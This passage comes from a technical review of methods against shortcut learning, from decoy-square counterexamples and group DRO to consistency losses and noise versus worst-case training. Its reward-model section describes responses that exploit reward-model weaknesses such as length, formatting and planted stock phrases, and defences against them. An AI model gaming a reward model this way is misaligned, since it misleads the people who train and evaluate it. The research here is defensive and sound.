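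Teso and Kersting allow three ways to change a part: give it a random value, give it an alternative value, or copy its value from another training example of the same class. Copying can fail completely for a spurious feature. If every picture of a shoe has a dark square in the corner, copying the corner from another shoe picture leaves a dark square that still reveals the class.

One experiment tested the counterexamples on a version of Decoy-MNIST that replaces the digits with 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. No user took part. The counterexamples were c copies of each training image, each with a random shade in the corner square.

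| Copies per image | Share of images left unedited | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 85.8% |

A single copy gives most of the improvement, even though the shade still matches the label in at least half of the training images. An explanation penalty reached 85.3% on the same data. This test is ideal for the edit because the shades in the test images are random, as they are in the copies.

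A second experiment used the small coloured grids of Ross and colleagues, in which the four corners and the top row each reveal the class. Teso and Kersting simulated a user who always wanted one of the two rules, and recoloured the pixels that the explanation wrongly highlighted. A linear classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features changed little after the corrections, while one that tends to use few features moved clearly towards the user's rule. Without corrections, this second classifier leaned towards the top row, whereas the neural network of Ross and colleagues always learned the corners. A shortcut that one type of model tends to learn may therefore be less of a problem for another.

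All the corrections in these experiments came from a program that marked every irrelevant part without error. A real user will overlook some. Teso and Kersting provide a little evidence that people can at least notice a wrong explanation. They showed 17 students a sequence of predictions from a learning system and asked whether the system had found the correct rule. 35% thought so when they saw no explanations, 65% when the explanations settled on the correct rule, and 12% when the explanations never did.

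Teso and Kersting's (2018) longer account, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, warns that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to the wrong parts, so it suggests showing none for the first few rounds. Slany's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, develops a more general form of CAIPI.

### Pairing responses with other prompts

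Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train a reward model, a network that scores responses so that the chatbot can learn to produce better ones. The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. People often prefer the longer response. If they did so 80% of the time, a reward model could be right 80% of the time using word count alone.

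Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, remove this advantage by pairing responses with prompts they do not belong to. The method needs no list of the traits in question, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase, because all of them move with the response. For each prompt, they draw two other examples at random from the dataset. The three examples contain six responses, which can form 15 pairs:

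| Pair, shown with the original prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | the human preference |
| One response belongs to the prompt | 8 | the one that belongs wins |
| Neither response belongs to the prompt | 6 | tie |

Every example yields 14 new pairs. In the eight where only one response belongs to the prompt, winners and losers come from the same pool of responses, so the winner is longer half the time, compared with about 60% in the original data. Across the original pair and these eight, the share is about 51%. The labels rest on the assumption that even the response people rejected is a reasonable answer to its own prompt, and better than an answer to a different one.

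Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues first trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. This increased the training data from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. They then trained the robust reward model in the same way. Both models started from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model from Google.

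On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was concentrated in difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, and in safety, where it rose from 78.5% to 83.9%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that traits such as length matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why accuracy did not rise there but not why it fell.

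The next test compared GPT-4's responses with those of two chatbots, one trained with each reward model. The chatbot trained with the robust model wrote responses that were 29% shorter on average, yet it beat GPT-4 slightly more often than the other chatbot did (43.3% vs. 41.1%). After a statistical adjustment for length, the win rates were 52.5% for the robust model's chatbot and 33.5% for the other. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3% on the adjusted measure, so length alone may account for a good part of the improvement.

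To test a trait other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred responses and retrained both reward models. They then generated up to 64 responses to each new prompt, added the phrase to some of them at random, and used each reward model to choose the best. The robust model chose responses with the phrase less often than the other did.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that their data remove any effect of such traits on the preference, but this conclusion seems too strong. When both responses belong to the prompt, the training data are unchanged, and the longer response still wins about 60% of the time. A reward model could fit all of the data by choosing the on-topic response, and the longer one when both are on topic. The new pairs don't rule this out, even with unlimited data. The shorter responses suggest that the network did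 not fully learn this rule, presumably because the new pairs made relevance to the prompt more useful to learn than length. This fits the account of Shen and colleagues, in which augmentation changes how easily a network learns each feature, better than it fits the independence argument.

Later work has built on the method and found that much remains to be fixed. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found the re-pairing effective and proposes adding adversarial examples to the training data. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 kinds of weakness, and tests of eight reward models found severe failures on some of them. Its remedy uses a small number of such pairs to find the directions in the network's internal representation that are associated with the weaknesses.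 It then removes those directions from the final step that computes the score, without changing the training data.

### What the successful cases have in common

In each of these studies, one edit changes all the spurious features together, so none of the studies had to vary a long list of features separately. Swapping a background replaces its water, reeds and sky at once. A single edit also changes all sixteen pixels of a decoy square, or both the length and formatting of a response.

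The researchers also had a reliable way to make the edit. They knew where the decoy square was because they had put it there, and re-pairing responses only requires shuffling them. Photographs take more work to edit. Chang and colleagues needed a box or an outline for every image they edited, and their advantage on ImageNet-9 narrowed when they added photographs without them. They suggest that existing segmentation networks could supply the outlines.

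Most of the tests were designed to break the one correlation that the edit targets, and some use nearly the same operation as the edit. They are a fair check of whether a network has stopped using a known feature, but a poor guide to how much accuracy will improve in practice, where other things also change. The camera trap tests come closest to practical conditions, and no single background edit made a clear difference there. The reward model results are more encouraging because Liu and colleagues used RewardBench, an outside test that was not designed around their method.

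Nearly all of these experiments also keep unedited examples in the training data, so few of them match the pure redraw that the independence argument describes. Where the edited examples are easy to recognise, as with backgrounds full of static, a network could in principle ignore the background in those examples and still use it in ordinary photographs. Random shades in a decoy square don't reveal which examples were edited, and the improvement there was the largest, from 48.2% to 85.8%.

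## How the cost grows with the number of features

Random shades in a decoy square remove one shortcut at little cost. It is less clear what happens with twenty irrelevant features, or a thousand. The usual argument that randomisation then becomes impractical has three premises:

1. To learn to ignore the irrelevant features, a model must see every combination of their values with every label.
2. Each additional feature multiplies the number of combinations.
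3. Someone must collect or create examples of each combination.

Twenty irrelevant features with two values each, together with a two-valued label, give 2^21 = 2,097,152 combinations, or *cells*. The 21,654 skin photographs in the ISIC collection could fill at most about 1% of them. Forty features would give about 2.2 trillion cells.

The multiplication is correct, and producing two million kinds of image would be expensive, but the argument holds only if a model must see every combination. Methods that balance groups require this, and some mixtures of edited and unedited data come close to requiring it, but a full redraw does not.

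### Methods that balance groups

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, leaves the images unaltered and changes what training minimises. It divides the training data into groups by label and spurious feature, then minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

R(θ) = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group g

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. Waterbirds over land are so rare that ordinary training can produce a model that does badly on them but still has a low average loss. Group DRO instead minimises the highest group loss, so it focuses on these waterbirds whenever their loss is the highest. The usual algorithm keeps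 a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses at every step, and trains on the weighted loss.

Reweighting, a form of rebalancing, gives every group the same total weight throughout training. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), reweighting and group DRO can both improve performance on the worst group, though group DRO is typically more effective. Reweighting requires group labels for the training examples but not for the test examples. *FairDropout* (2025) calls this labelling prohibitively costly for large datasets because it requires expertise in each task.

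The combinatorial argument applies fully to these methods, because a group with no examples has no average loss to minimise. In practice, the rarest groups run out of examples long before there are twenty features. In Waterbirds, about 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. Suppose the images had other binary features that also matched the label 95% of the time, independently of one another and of the background. With two features, counting the background, about 12 images would have both mismatched to the label. With three, the expected number of images with all three mismatched is 0.6, and an expected 50 such images would require a dataset of 400,000.

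Some evidence suggests that small groups limit the results even with a single spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares group DRO with DFR, which retrains part of the network on a small balanced subset of the data. Group DRO generally did better, but total training time rose substantially. The study suggests that a few minority examples may not represent their group well, which would limit how well either method can perform.

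A method called CFKD produced larger gains in that comparison. It edits images to flip the spurious feature, so it can add examples to a rare group instead of giving more weight to the few already there. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) argues that methods like DFR scale very badly to several spurious correlations because the groups become even smaller, and that CFKD does not have this problem. The first claim follows from the arithmetic, but the second is less certain because the paper promotes CFKD and each additional feature still needs a reliable edit.

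Groups can be made larger by defining them for each feature separately. Twenty binary features and a binary label then give 20 × 4 = 80 groups instead of two million, and each image belongs to twenty of them. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) points out, standard group DRO does not allow this because each example can belong to only one group. The maximum loss over overlapping groups is still well defined, but minimising it protects only against reliance on single features, not on combinations of them.

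### Redrawing every feature at once

The independence argument for redrawing holds for any number of features. In p′(y, c, s) = p(y, c) q(s), s can stand for one feature or a list of twenty. A program that tosses twenty coins for each ISIC photograph and edits the image to match makes 433,080 tosses in total. Nearly all of the two million cells remain empty, but each combination of features is equally likely under either label.

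Changing all the features together matters because a majority vote of them could otherwise remain a shortcut. If all twenty match the label and each edit changes only one, as in Teso and Kersting's counterexamples, the vote would still be right on every edited example.

After a full redraw, what remains is correlation by chance. Suppose someone fits a linear regression that predicts the label from D redrawn features alone, using N examples. The features carry no information, but the regression will still fit part of the label's variation. On average, the share of variance it explains is

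D / (N − 1)

Once the mean is subtracted, the N labels can vary in N − 1 independent directions. Each unrelated feature lets the regression fit one more direction, which on average contains an equal share of the variance, so D unrelated features fit an average share of D/(N − 1) by chance. To keep this chance share at 1%, the number of examples must grow linearly with D, at about 100 per feature. Twenty features need 2,001 examples. For the ISIC photographs, the chance share would be 0.09%.

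If each photograph appears K times with independent redraws, the share falls further, to D / (NK − 1). Ten redraws of 2,000 photographs therefore reduce the share as much as using 20,000 photographs would, but they add no information about lesions.

A linear model can use features only separately, but more flexible models can also use products of features, and each product counts as another term in the formula. The table shows how many examples are needed to keep the chance share at 1% with twenty binary features.

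| What the model can use | Number of terms | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 20 | 2,001 |
| Also all pairs | 210 | 21,001 |
| Also all triples | 1,350 | 135,001 |
| Every combination | 1,048,575 | 104,857,501 |

The last row describes a model that stores a separate answer for each combination of features, like a lookup table. The first premise is roughly right for such a model, which needs on the order of 2^D examples. If twenty features were each redrawn once by a fair coin flip, about 98% of the ISIC photographs would have a unique combination. The model could therefore give almost every training photograph its correct label without using the lesion.

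This failure is memorisation and not a shortcut, because the stored answers do not shift predictions on new photographs in any consistent direction. It can still stop a network from learning the core feature, as in the model of Shen and colleagues. Redrawing the spurious features each time a photograph is used makes the stored answers useless, because the photograph returns with a different combination. Neural networks fall between the first and last rows. Simplicity bias suggests that they start near the first row, but a large network trained for long enough on fixed data can memorise a great deal.

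A linear model doesn't even need to sample the combinations. Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, in *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples*, derive the exact average of the squared error over all possible random edits of an image. It has two parts: the error on the average edited image, and the variance of the model's output across the edits. If the D irrelevant features are redrawn independently, the variance is

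w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + … + w_D²v_D

where w_d is the model's weight on feature d and v_d is the variance of its redrawn values. Averaging over all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty binary features therefore takes twenty terms. The average edited image carries no information about the label in those features, and any weight on them adds to the variance, so the best weights are zero. For neural networks, Balestriero and colleagues obtain a similar expression only as an approximation.

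### Balanced designs

Engineers have long had a related problem when testing machines with many settings. They can't try every combination of twenty settings, so they choose a small set of runs in which the settings are balanced against each other. A Plackett–Burman design with 24 runs can handle up to 23 settings with two values each. For any two settings, each of the four pairs of values occurs in exactly six runs, so no two settings are correlated.

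With twenty irrelevant features, 24 images, twelve from each class, are enough to make every feature uncorrelated with the label and with every other feature. This disproves the claim that removing the correlations requires two million cells.

But balance between pairs does not rule out every shortcut. Write the two values of each feature as −1 and +1, toss a fair coin for s₁ and another for s₂, and let the label be their product:

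y = s₁ · s₂

The label is +1 half the time whether s₁ is +1 or −1, and it is also uncorrelated with s₂. But s₁ and s₂ together determine the label exactly. Checking each feature's correlation with the label would not reveal this pattern. A linear model with separate weights for s₁ and s₂ could not use it, but a small neural network could.

The solution is to use the same list of combinations for both classes. Applying all 24 runs of the design to both benign and malignant lesions takes 48 images, and each combination then appears equally often with each label. No product of the irrelevant features can predict the label in these images. But the network is trained on only 24 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, so its behaviour on the rest depends on how it generalises. Random redraws cover many more combinations and are easier to set up, but the balance is only approximate.

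### When unedited examples stay in the training data

Most experiments with known shortcuts mix edited copies with the original examples. In that case, the cost can still grow exponentially with the number of features. The calculation below is not from a published paper.

Suppose there are D binary features, and in every original example all of them equal the label y. The two labels are equally common. Each original has K copies, in which fair coins decide all D features. Now consider only the examples where all the features agree with one another. Every original is such an example, and its features are right about the label. In a copy, the features all equal y with probability 1/2^D, and they all equal the wrong label with the same probability. For each original there are on average 1 + K/2^D examples where the features agree and are right, out of 1 + 2K/2^D where they agree. The probability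 that they are right is therefore

(1 + K/2^D) / (1 + 2K/2^D)

With a single feature and one randomised copy per original, the rule "if all the features agree, follow them" gives the right label for 75% of the examples it applies to. With ten features and one copy, it is right for 99.9% of them, because all ten features almost never agree in a random copy. The training data then contain almost no examples that contradict the rule.

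Setting the probability equal to p and solving for K gives

K = 2^D × (1 − p) / (2p − 1)

To reduce p to 55%, K must be 4.5 × 2^D, which is 9 copies for one feature and 4,608 for ten.

A model that can only add up the features does much better. If we write the features and the label as −1 and +1 and fit a linear regression to the same mixture using only the irrelevant features, its output is D / (D + K) when all of those features are +1. An output of 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 55%, requires K = 9D.

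| Number of features | Probability right when all agree, with one copy | Copies for 55%, any combination | Copies for 55%, linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 97.1% | 144 | 45 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4,608 | 90 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 4,718,592 | 180 |

The exponential cost comes entirely from keeping the originals. Without them, the features are right half the time when they agree, for any D and any K. Giving the originals less weight has the same effect on these probabilities as adding copies. Extra copies do not help if their total weight stays fixed, as in the loss that Heo and colleagues use for training with noise, which averages the copies.

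The harm from the remaining pattern depends on the core features and the new data. If the core features fully determine the label, a network can fit all the training data without the spurious features. If they don't, the best predictor on the mixture will also use the spurious features whenever those all agree. When the spurious features vary separately in new data, they will rarely all agree, so the damage is small. It could be severe if they change together, for example when a hospital replaces all its equipment at once.

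*Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2022) shows how much keeping the original images in the training set can reduce accuracy. Its experiments used the same kind of coloured digits as Ilse and colleagues. A classifier that ignores colour can reach about 75% accuracy on these at best. Each image had a copy with a random colour and the same label. A network trained on the originals and copies together did no better than 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

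Colour is only one attribute, but setting each of its three channels to a random value from 0 to 255 gives 2^24 possible colours, as many as there are combinations of 24 binary features. A random copy is almost never the plain red or green of the originals, so a network can recognise an original by its colour and apply the old rule to it. Another version of the experiment, in which copies sometimes switched between red and green, seemed to do somewhat better. This fits the explanation, because those copies directly contradict the rule. However, a network also treats similar colours alike, so the count of exact colours overstates the problem.

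Huang and colleagues also prove that plain training on originals and copies generally misses the best solution, even with unlimited data. In their example, the label is y = x + ε, where x is the core feature and ε is random noise. The spurious feature s equals y in the originals and is absent at test time, so the best weights are 1 on x and 0 on s. If x has variance 1, ε has variance 0.25, and s is redrawn in each copy with the same variance as y, their formula gives weights of about 0.94 on x and 0.13 on s. Training on the copies alone would give the best weights.

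The loss can also be modest. In another of their experiments, on predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds, they added one binary feature indicating whether the target was above the median, then reversed the link at test time. The error was 1.97 with ordinary training, 1.36 when each original example had a copy with a random value for the feature, and 1.23 without the spurious feature. A single binary feature is the least demanding case in the table above, and one copy of each example removed most of the error the feature had added. When 40% of the targets contained errors, the same method reduced the error from 5.30 only to 3.47.

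Dropping the originals also has a disadvantage, as the results for ImageNet-9 show. Huang and colleagues compared several ways to train on photographs with swapped backgrounds. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the original photographs, on objects with a background from a random class, and on objects with a background from the next class in the list.

| Training | Original | Random-class background | Next-class background |
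|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 69.4 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Edited only | 49.4 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Both | 64.0 | 58.1 | 48.2 |
| Both, with outputs kept similar | 70.8 | 65.4 | 64.1 |
| Both, with losses kept similar | 72.9 | 63.5 | 62.0 |

The network trained only on edited photographs was about equally accurate on all three tests, so it seems to have gained little from the usual backgrounds. It was 20 points worse on ordinary photographs than a network trained on them. That figure comes from earlier researchers, whose training may have differed in other ways. Adding the original photographs back to the training set improved accuracy on ordinary photographs but opened a 16-point gap between them and photographs with next-class backgrounds.

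*PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (2024) gives a theoretical warning against such mixtures. It constructs a classification problem where two examples are enough to learn the rule without augmentation, but no number of examples is enough with augmentation if training does not distinguish edited copies from originals. A constructed problem is weak evidence about typical data, but this one shows that adding correct-looking copies can do harm.

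### Keeping each copy tied to its original

The last two rows of the ImageNet-9 table use a *consistency loss*, an extra term that grows when the network treats an original and its edited copy differently. The version that Huang and colleagues propose compares the two losses. If ℓ is the loss on the original and ℓ′ the loss on the copy, training minimises

½ℓ + ½ℓ′ + λ(√ℓ − √ℓ′)²

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. On the coloured digits this reached about 72%, compared with 50% or less for plain training on the same images.

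The extra term removes the advantage that the originals give a shortcut. Suppose a network is confident on an original because all ten irrelevant features agree, and less confident on a copy where they don't. The difference adds to the loss for that pair, whether or not all ten agree in any other copy, so one copy per original is informative even when D is large. In Huang and colleagues' linear example, the weight on the spurious feature goes to zero as λ grows.

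Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, calculate the saving for linear regression. There are d features in total, and the edits change d_aug independent directions among them without affecting the label. The noise in the labels has variance σ². The expected excess error is

- (d − d_aug) σ² / N with an exact consistency requirement
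- (d − d_aug + d′) σ² / N with plain training on originals and copies, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug

In an example with 30 features, 50 training examples and a noise variance of 1, edits that change 25 directions give an excess error of 0.1 with consistency and between 0.1 and 0.6 without it. Each additional irrelevant direction adds at most σ²/N to the excess error of plain training, so this bound also grows linearly. The calculation assumes ordinary label noise and no spurious correlation.

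The saving also appears in a neural network. Yang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and varied the number of edited copies per photograph.

| Copies per photograph | Plain training | With a consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| 7 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 69.3% | 70.3% |

One copy with the consistency loss was better than fifteen without it. The comparison used the ordinary test set, so it is evidence about how efficiently a network learns from edits, not about whether it avoids shortcuts.

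Consistency losses also require a record of which copy belongs to which original, and Huang and colleagues note that using pairs doubles the computation compared with using only one image from each pair. These losses don't always help. In a test with rotated digits where the training edits already covered all 360 degrees, none of their consistency losses improved on plain augmentation.

### The cost of making the edits

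A full redraw avoids the exponential number of combinations, but someone still has to edit each feature. A skin photograph may need one tool to add and remove patches, another for rulers, and others for hair, lighting and image scale. The number of tools grows in proportion to the number of separate edits, and each tool needs testing. In practice, building and testing these tools may limit the method more than computation does.

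Damage to the core features also accumulates. If each of twenty edits leaves the lesion intact in 98% of photographs, and the failures are independent, the lesion is still intact after all twenty in only 0.98^20 ≈ 67% of photographs. To raise that to 90%, each edit would have to leave the lesion intact about 99.5% of the time.

Unless the editing tools leave no trace, the editor has to process every feature in every photograph, including features that end up with their original value. Changing a feature only when the coin flip gives a different value would halve the work, to an average of ten features per photograph, and about 82% of photographs would survive. But visible traces of editing would then reveal the label, as they can with pasted patches.

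Yang and colleagues measured the effect of applying more random transformations, such as crops and flips, one after another.

| Transformations in sequence | Plain training | With a consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 69.7% | 69.0% |

Plain training benefited from up to five transformations and then levelled off. Training with the consistency loss did worse with ten transformations than with one. Yang and colleagues believe this is because the loss forces the network to give the same answer for images whose content has changed. Accuracy fell much further on rotated digits when Ilse and colleagues applied all ten of their candidate edits. These drops in performance are a stronger argument against randomising everything than the number of cells is, because more data cannot help when the images no longer show the object.

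### How many random draws are enough

Balestriero and colleagues compared random sampling with their exact average. Estimating the loss correctly for a single simple image of 64 by 64 pixels under random shifts took between 1,000 and 10,000 draws. With many training images, each image needs fewer draws, but they found that even with thousands of images, an accurate estimate needed at least 50 draws per image.

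Accuracy improved faster than this suggests. The next table gives a linear model's test accuracy on handwritten digits. The edits were random shifts, changes of size and rotations of up to 20 degrees. The last column uses the exact average, equivalent to infinitely many draws.

| Training images | 1 draw each | 10 draws each | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4% | 24.3% | 33.4% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 45.2% | 48.6% |
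| 10,000 | 47.8% | 56.3% | 57.2% |

With 10,000 images, ten draws come within a point of the best possible result, but with 100 images they fall far short. Using fifty draws adds less work than it might seem to, because networks usually train on each image many times and can use a new draw each time. However, the experiment used the same few kinds of edit throughout, so it does not show how the number of draws needed grows as features are added.

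*Domain randomisation* in robotics is a practical test of randomising many features. A simulator randomly varies a scene's appearance or physics so that a network trained in simulation will also work in reality. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table using simulated images with random textures, lighting, camera positions and distracting objects. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres without training on any real images. Most of these features vary continuously, so no dataset could have contained every combination.

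A simulator also avoids most of the editing work. The program sets the lighting and textures before it draws the image, so nothing needs to be cut out or repaired. But training can still take a great deal of computation. OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019, needed roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience in simulations that varied many physical and visual parameters. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the randomisation, because controlling a hand with many joints is difficult in itself.

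The random values do not have to include those in the test data. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to track what a user asks for in a conversation, such as a taxi to a particular place. Its accuracy was 48.4% when the test conversations contained unfamiliar place names. They added copies of the training examples with the letters of each name scrambled, turning "cambridge" into "bmcedrgia". Accuracy rose to 53.1%, and to 56.1% with their consistency loss. None of the scrambled names was a real place, but the variety made memorising particular names less useful.

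Randomising fewer features also limits the cost. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Irena Gao and colleagues studied this using wildlife photographs and other data. The background of a wildlife photograph identifies the camera, which is irrelevant, but it also shows the habitat, which helps to identify the animal. They pasted animals onto empty backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species, so that the camera varied while the habitat remained plausible. Models trained with these edits performed better at new locations than models trained with general-purpose augmentation or with everything that differs between cameras randomised. This approach requires knowing which parts of the background are useful, which becomes harder as the number of features grows.

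## Adding noise to many features that repeat the same signal

Adding noise to a feature is easier than redrawing it. A program needs only a mask and a source of random numbers, not a tool for pasting patches or repairing backgrounds. But part of the original signal remains, and a model can recover more of it when more features carry it. For example, a hundred noisy pixels that all started with the same value reveal a lot about the label, even if each one reveals little.

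Heo and colleagues show this in their Proposition 1 with a small regression problem. Its features all repeat one signal, like the pixels of a decoy square, whereas the twenty attributes in the last section vary separately.

### One core feature and D copies of the label

The label y is a number. Each of the D irrelevant features equals y exactly, and the single core feature c equals y plus a random error of variance 1/K. Here K is the precision of the core feature, not the number of copies of an example as in the last section. With K = 10, the core feature is typically off by about 0.3.

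A linear regression on these data can predict y perfectly from the irrelevant features, so it gives no weight to the core feature. Now suppose that training adds independent noise of variance v to every irrelevant feature. Write S for the total weight on the irrelevant features and w for the weight on the core feature. The model's output is then

(S + w) y + (noise from the irrelevant features) + w × (error of the core feature)

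If the labels are spread over a very wide range, S + w must equal 1, because otherwise the error would be huge for large labels. So w = 1 − S. For a given S, the noise does the least damage when every irrelevant feature has the same weight, S/D. It then adds D × (S/D)² × v = vS²/D to the average squared error, which is in total

vS²/D + (1 − S)²/K

The derivative with respect to S is zero when vS/D = (1 − S)/K, which gives

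S = (D/v) / (D/v + K)

When v = 1, each irrelevant feature has weight 1/(D + K) and the core feature has weight K/(D + K), as in Proposition 1. The table uses K = 10. Its third column uses v = 4 (a standard deviation of 2), the strongest noise Heo and colleagues tried.

| Irrelevant features | Their total weight, v = 1 | Their total weight, v = 4 | Noise variance needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
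| 1 | 9% | 2% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 9 |
| 100 | 91% | 71% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% | 900 |

Moderate noise is enough to suppress the shortcut when there is one irrelevant feature, but when there are a hundred, the same noise leaves 91% of the weight on the shortcut. If all the irrelevant features later move by one unit while the true label stays the same, the prediction moves by 0.91.

Stronger noise would help, but its variance has to grow in proportion to D. A variance of 90 is a standard deviation of about 9.5, while a pixel limited to values between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. A program could still feed the network values far outside that range, but they would no longer form an image. If it clipped them to the range, nearly every pixel would become fully black or fully white, more or less at random, which would be close to a redraw.

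### The assumptions behind the formula

Assuming widely spread labels makes little difference here. If the labels have variance 1, as when half are −1 and half are +1, the denominator becomes D/v + K + 1. For D = 100 and v = 1, this lowers the total irrelevant weight from 90.9% to 90.1%.

The proof in Heo and colleagues' appendix gives the wrong value for P. It defines P as 1 divided by the sum of the features' precisions (a precision is 1 divided by a variance). That sum is D + K, so P should be 1/(D + K), but the appendix has P = D + K. The weights in the proposition follow from the correct value, so this slip doesn't affect the result.

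The proof also leaves out the unedited examples, which is a more important simplification. The training method it describes adds the loss on the original input to the loss on the noisy copies. If the two losses count equally, the average noise variance is v/2, because the original has no noise and the copies have variance v. For v = 1, including the originals raises the total weight on irrelevant features from 9% to 17% when there is one such feature, and from 91% to 95% when there are a hundred. Keeping the originals also makes the problem worse for redrawing, but with added noise the problem remains even without them.

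### Why more copies weaken the noise

The model recovers the label y by averaging the D noisy copies. Their independent errors partly cancel, so the mean equals y plus noise of variance v/D. With a hundred copies and v = 1, the noise variance is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the core feature. The best regression weights each source by its precision (the inverse of its noise variance), so the mean of the copies gets ten times the weight of the core feature.

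A full redraw leaves no signal to recover, so averaging a hundred redrawn features gives no more information about y than one of them does.

Adding the same random amount to all the irrelevant features of an example works only if the features are exact copies. Averaging the copies then doesn't cancel the noise, and for v = 1 and K = 10 the total weight stays at 9% however many copies there are. But if one pixel equals y and another equals 2y, subtracting the first from the second removes the shared noise and gives y exactly.

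The percentages in the table are only illustrative, because real features are rarely perfect copies of the label and a network is not a linear regression. Of the four image datasets, the harder Decoy-MNIST of Heo and colleagues is closest to the case in the calculation, since they point out that every pixel in its decoy half indicates the label. Training with noise did much worse on it than training against the worst change, as the calculation would suggest.

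### Average change and worst-case change

*Robust training* replaces the average over random changes with the worst change within a set range. In the linear example, suppose each irrelevant feature can move by at most k. The worst change moves all of them in the direction that increases the error. Each has weight S/D, so the output moves by

D × k × S/D = kS

The worst change moves the output by kS, regardless of the number of features, D. Random noise with a standard deviation of k typically moves it by only kS/√D. The worst change therefore has ten times the effect of typical noise with a hundred features, and a hundred times the effect with ten thousand.

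The two kinds of training amount to different penalties on the weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) recalls the well-known result that adding noise to the features of a linear regression is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Splitting a weight among many features makes this sum smaller, so the penalty on a repeated signal almost disappears. For the worst case, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give an exact formula. If r is the error on an example before any change, the largest possible squared error when every feature can move by k is

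(|r| + k × sum of the absolute weights)²

If the model splits a weight among copies of a feature and all the shares have the same sign, the sum of absolute weights stays the same. The formula also holds when only the masked features can change, provided the sum covers only those features.

Applying it to the problem in Proposition 1 gives a quite different result from the table above, though neither paper includes this calculation. With K = 10, normally distributed errors in the core feature and training only on the worst-case loss, the best total irrelevant weight is zero once k reaches about 0.40, whether D is 1 or 1,000. If the loss on the unedited examples counts equally, k must reach about 0.79 for the weight to be zero. Noise needed a standard deviation of 9.5 to reduce the weight to 10% for a hundred features, and no finite amount of noise reduces it to zero.

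The range still has to be large enough. If k is below about 0.25, the best model relies entirely on the irrelevant features, because even after the worst change they predict the label better than the imprecise core feature does. The model switches abruptly between relying fully on the irrelevant features and ignoring them, which is typical of penalties on absolute weights because they tend to set some weights exactly to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same tendency on data from 442 diabetes patients, where worst-case training gave almost the same weights as the Lasso, a standard method for selecting a few features.

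The √D gap also appears in classifiers trained in the ordinary way. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the smallest change that can alter a classifier's answer with the change needed in a random direction. For an input with d dimensions, the random change must be about √d times as large. They prove this for linear classifiers, and for other classifiers when the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to the input. They also find that the estimate fits image networks well. A network can therefore seem insensitive to noise on a region while still depending on it heavily.

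They also studied a mixture of the two, in which the search for the worst change is limited to m randomly chosen directions. The change then has to be √(d/m) times as large as the unrestricted worst case. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so searching a small share of the directions finds much smaller harmful changes than random noise does. The pixels under a mask are not a random selection, and a network that has learned the shortcut is probably more sensitive to them than this formula implies.

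Heo and colleagues present Proposition 1 as showing a drawback of robust training in general, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding the worst change when many features are irrelevant. But the proposition covers only average noise. In a linear model, the worst change is easy to calculate, and more copies do not weaken it. The difficulty they describe arises in deep networks, where a program has to approximate the worst change.

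### Three ways to train on changes under a mask

All three methods of Heo and colleagues approximate the same objective. For an input x with label y and a mask m, which is 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α × max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

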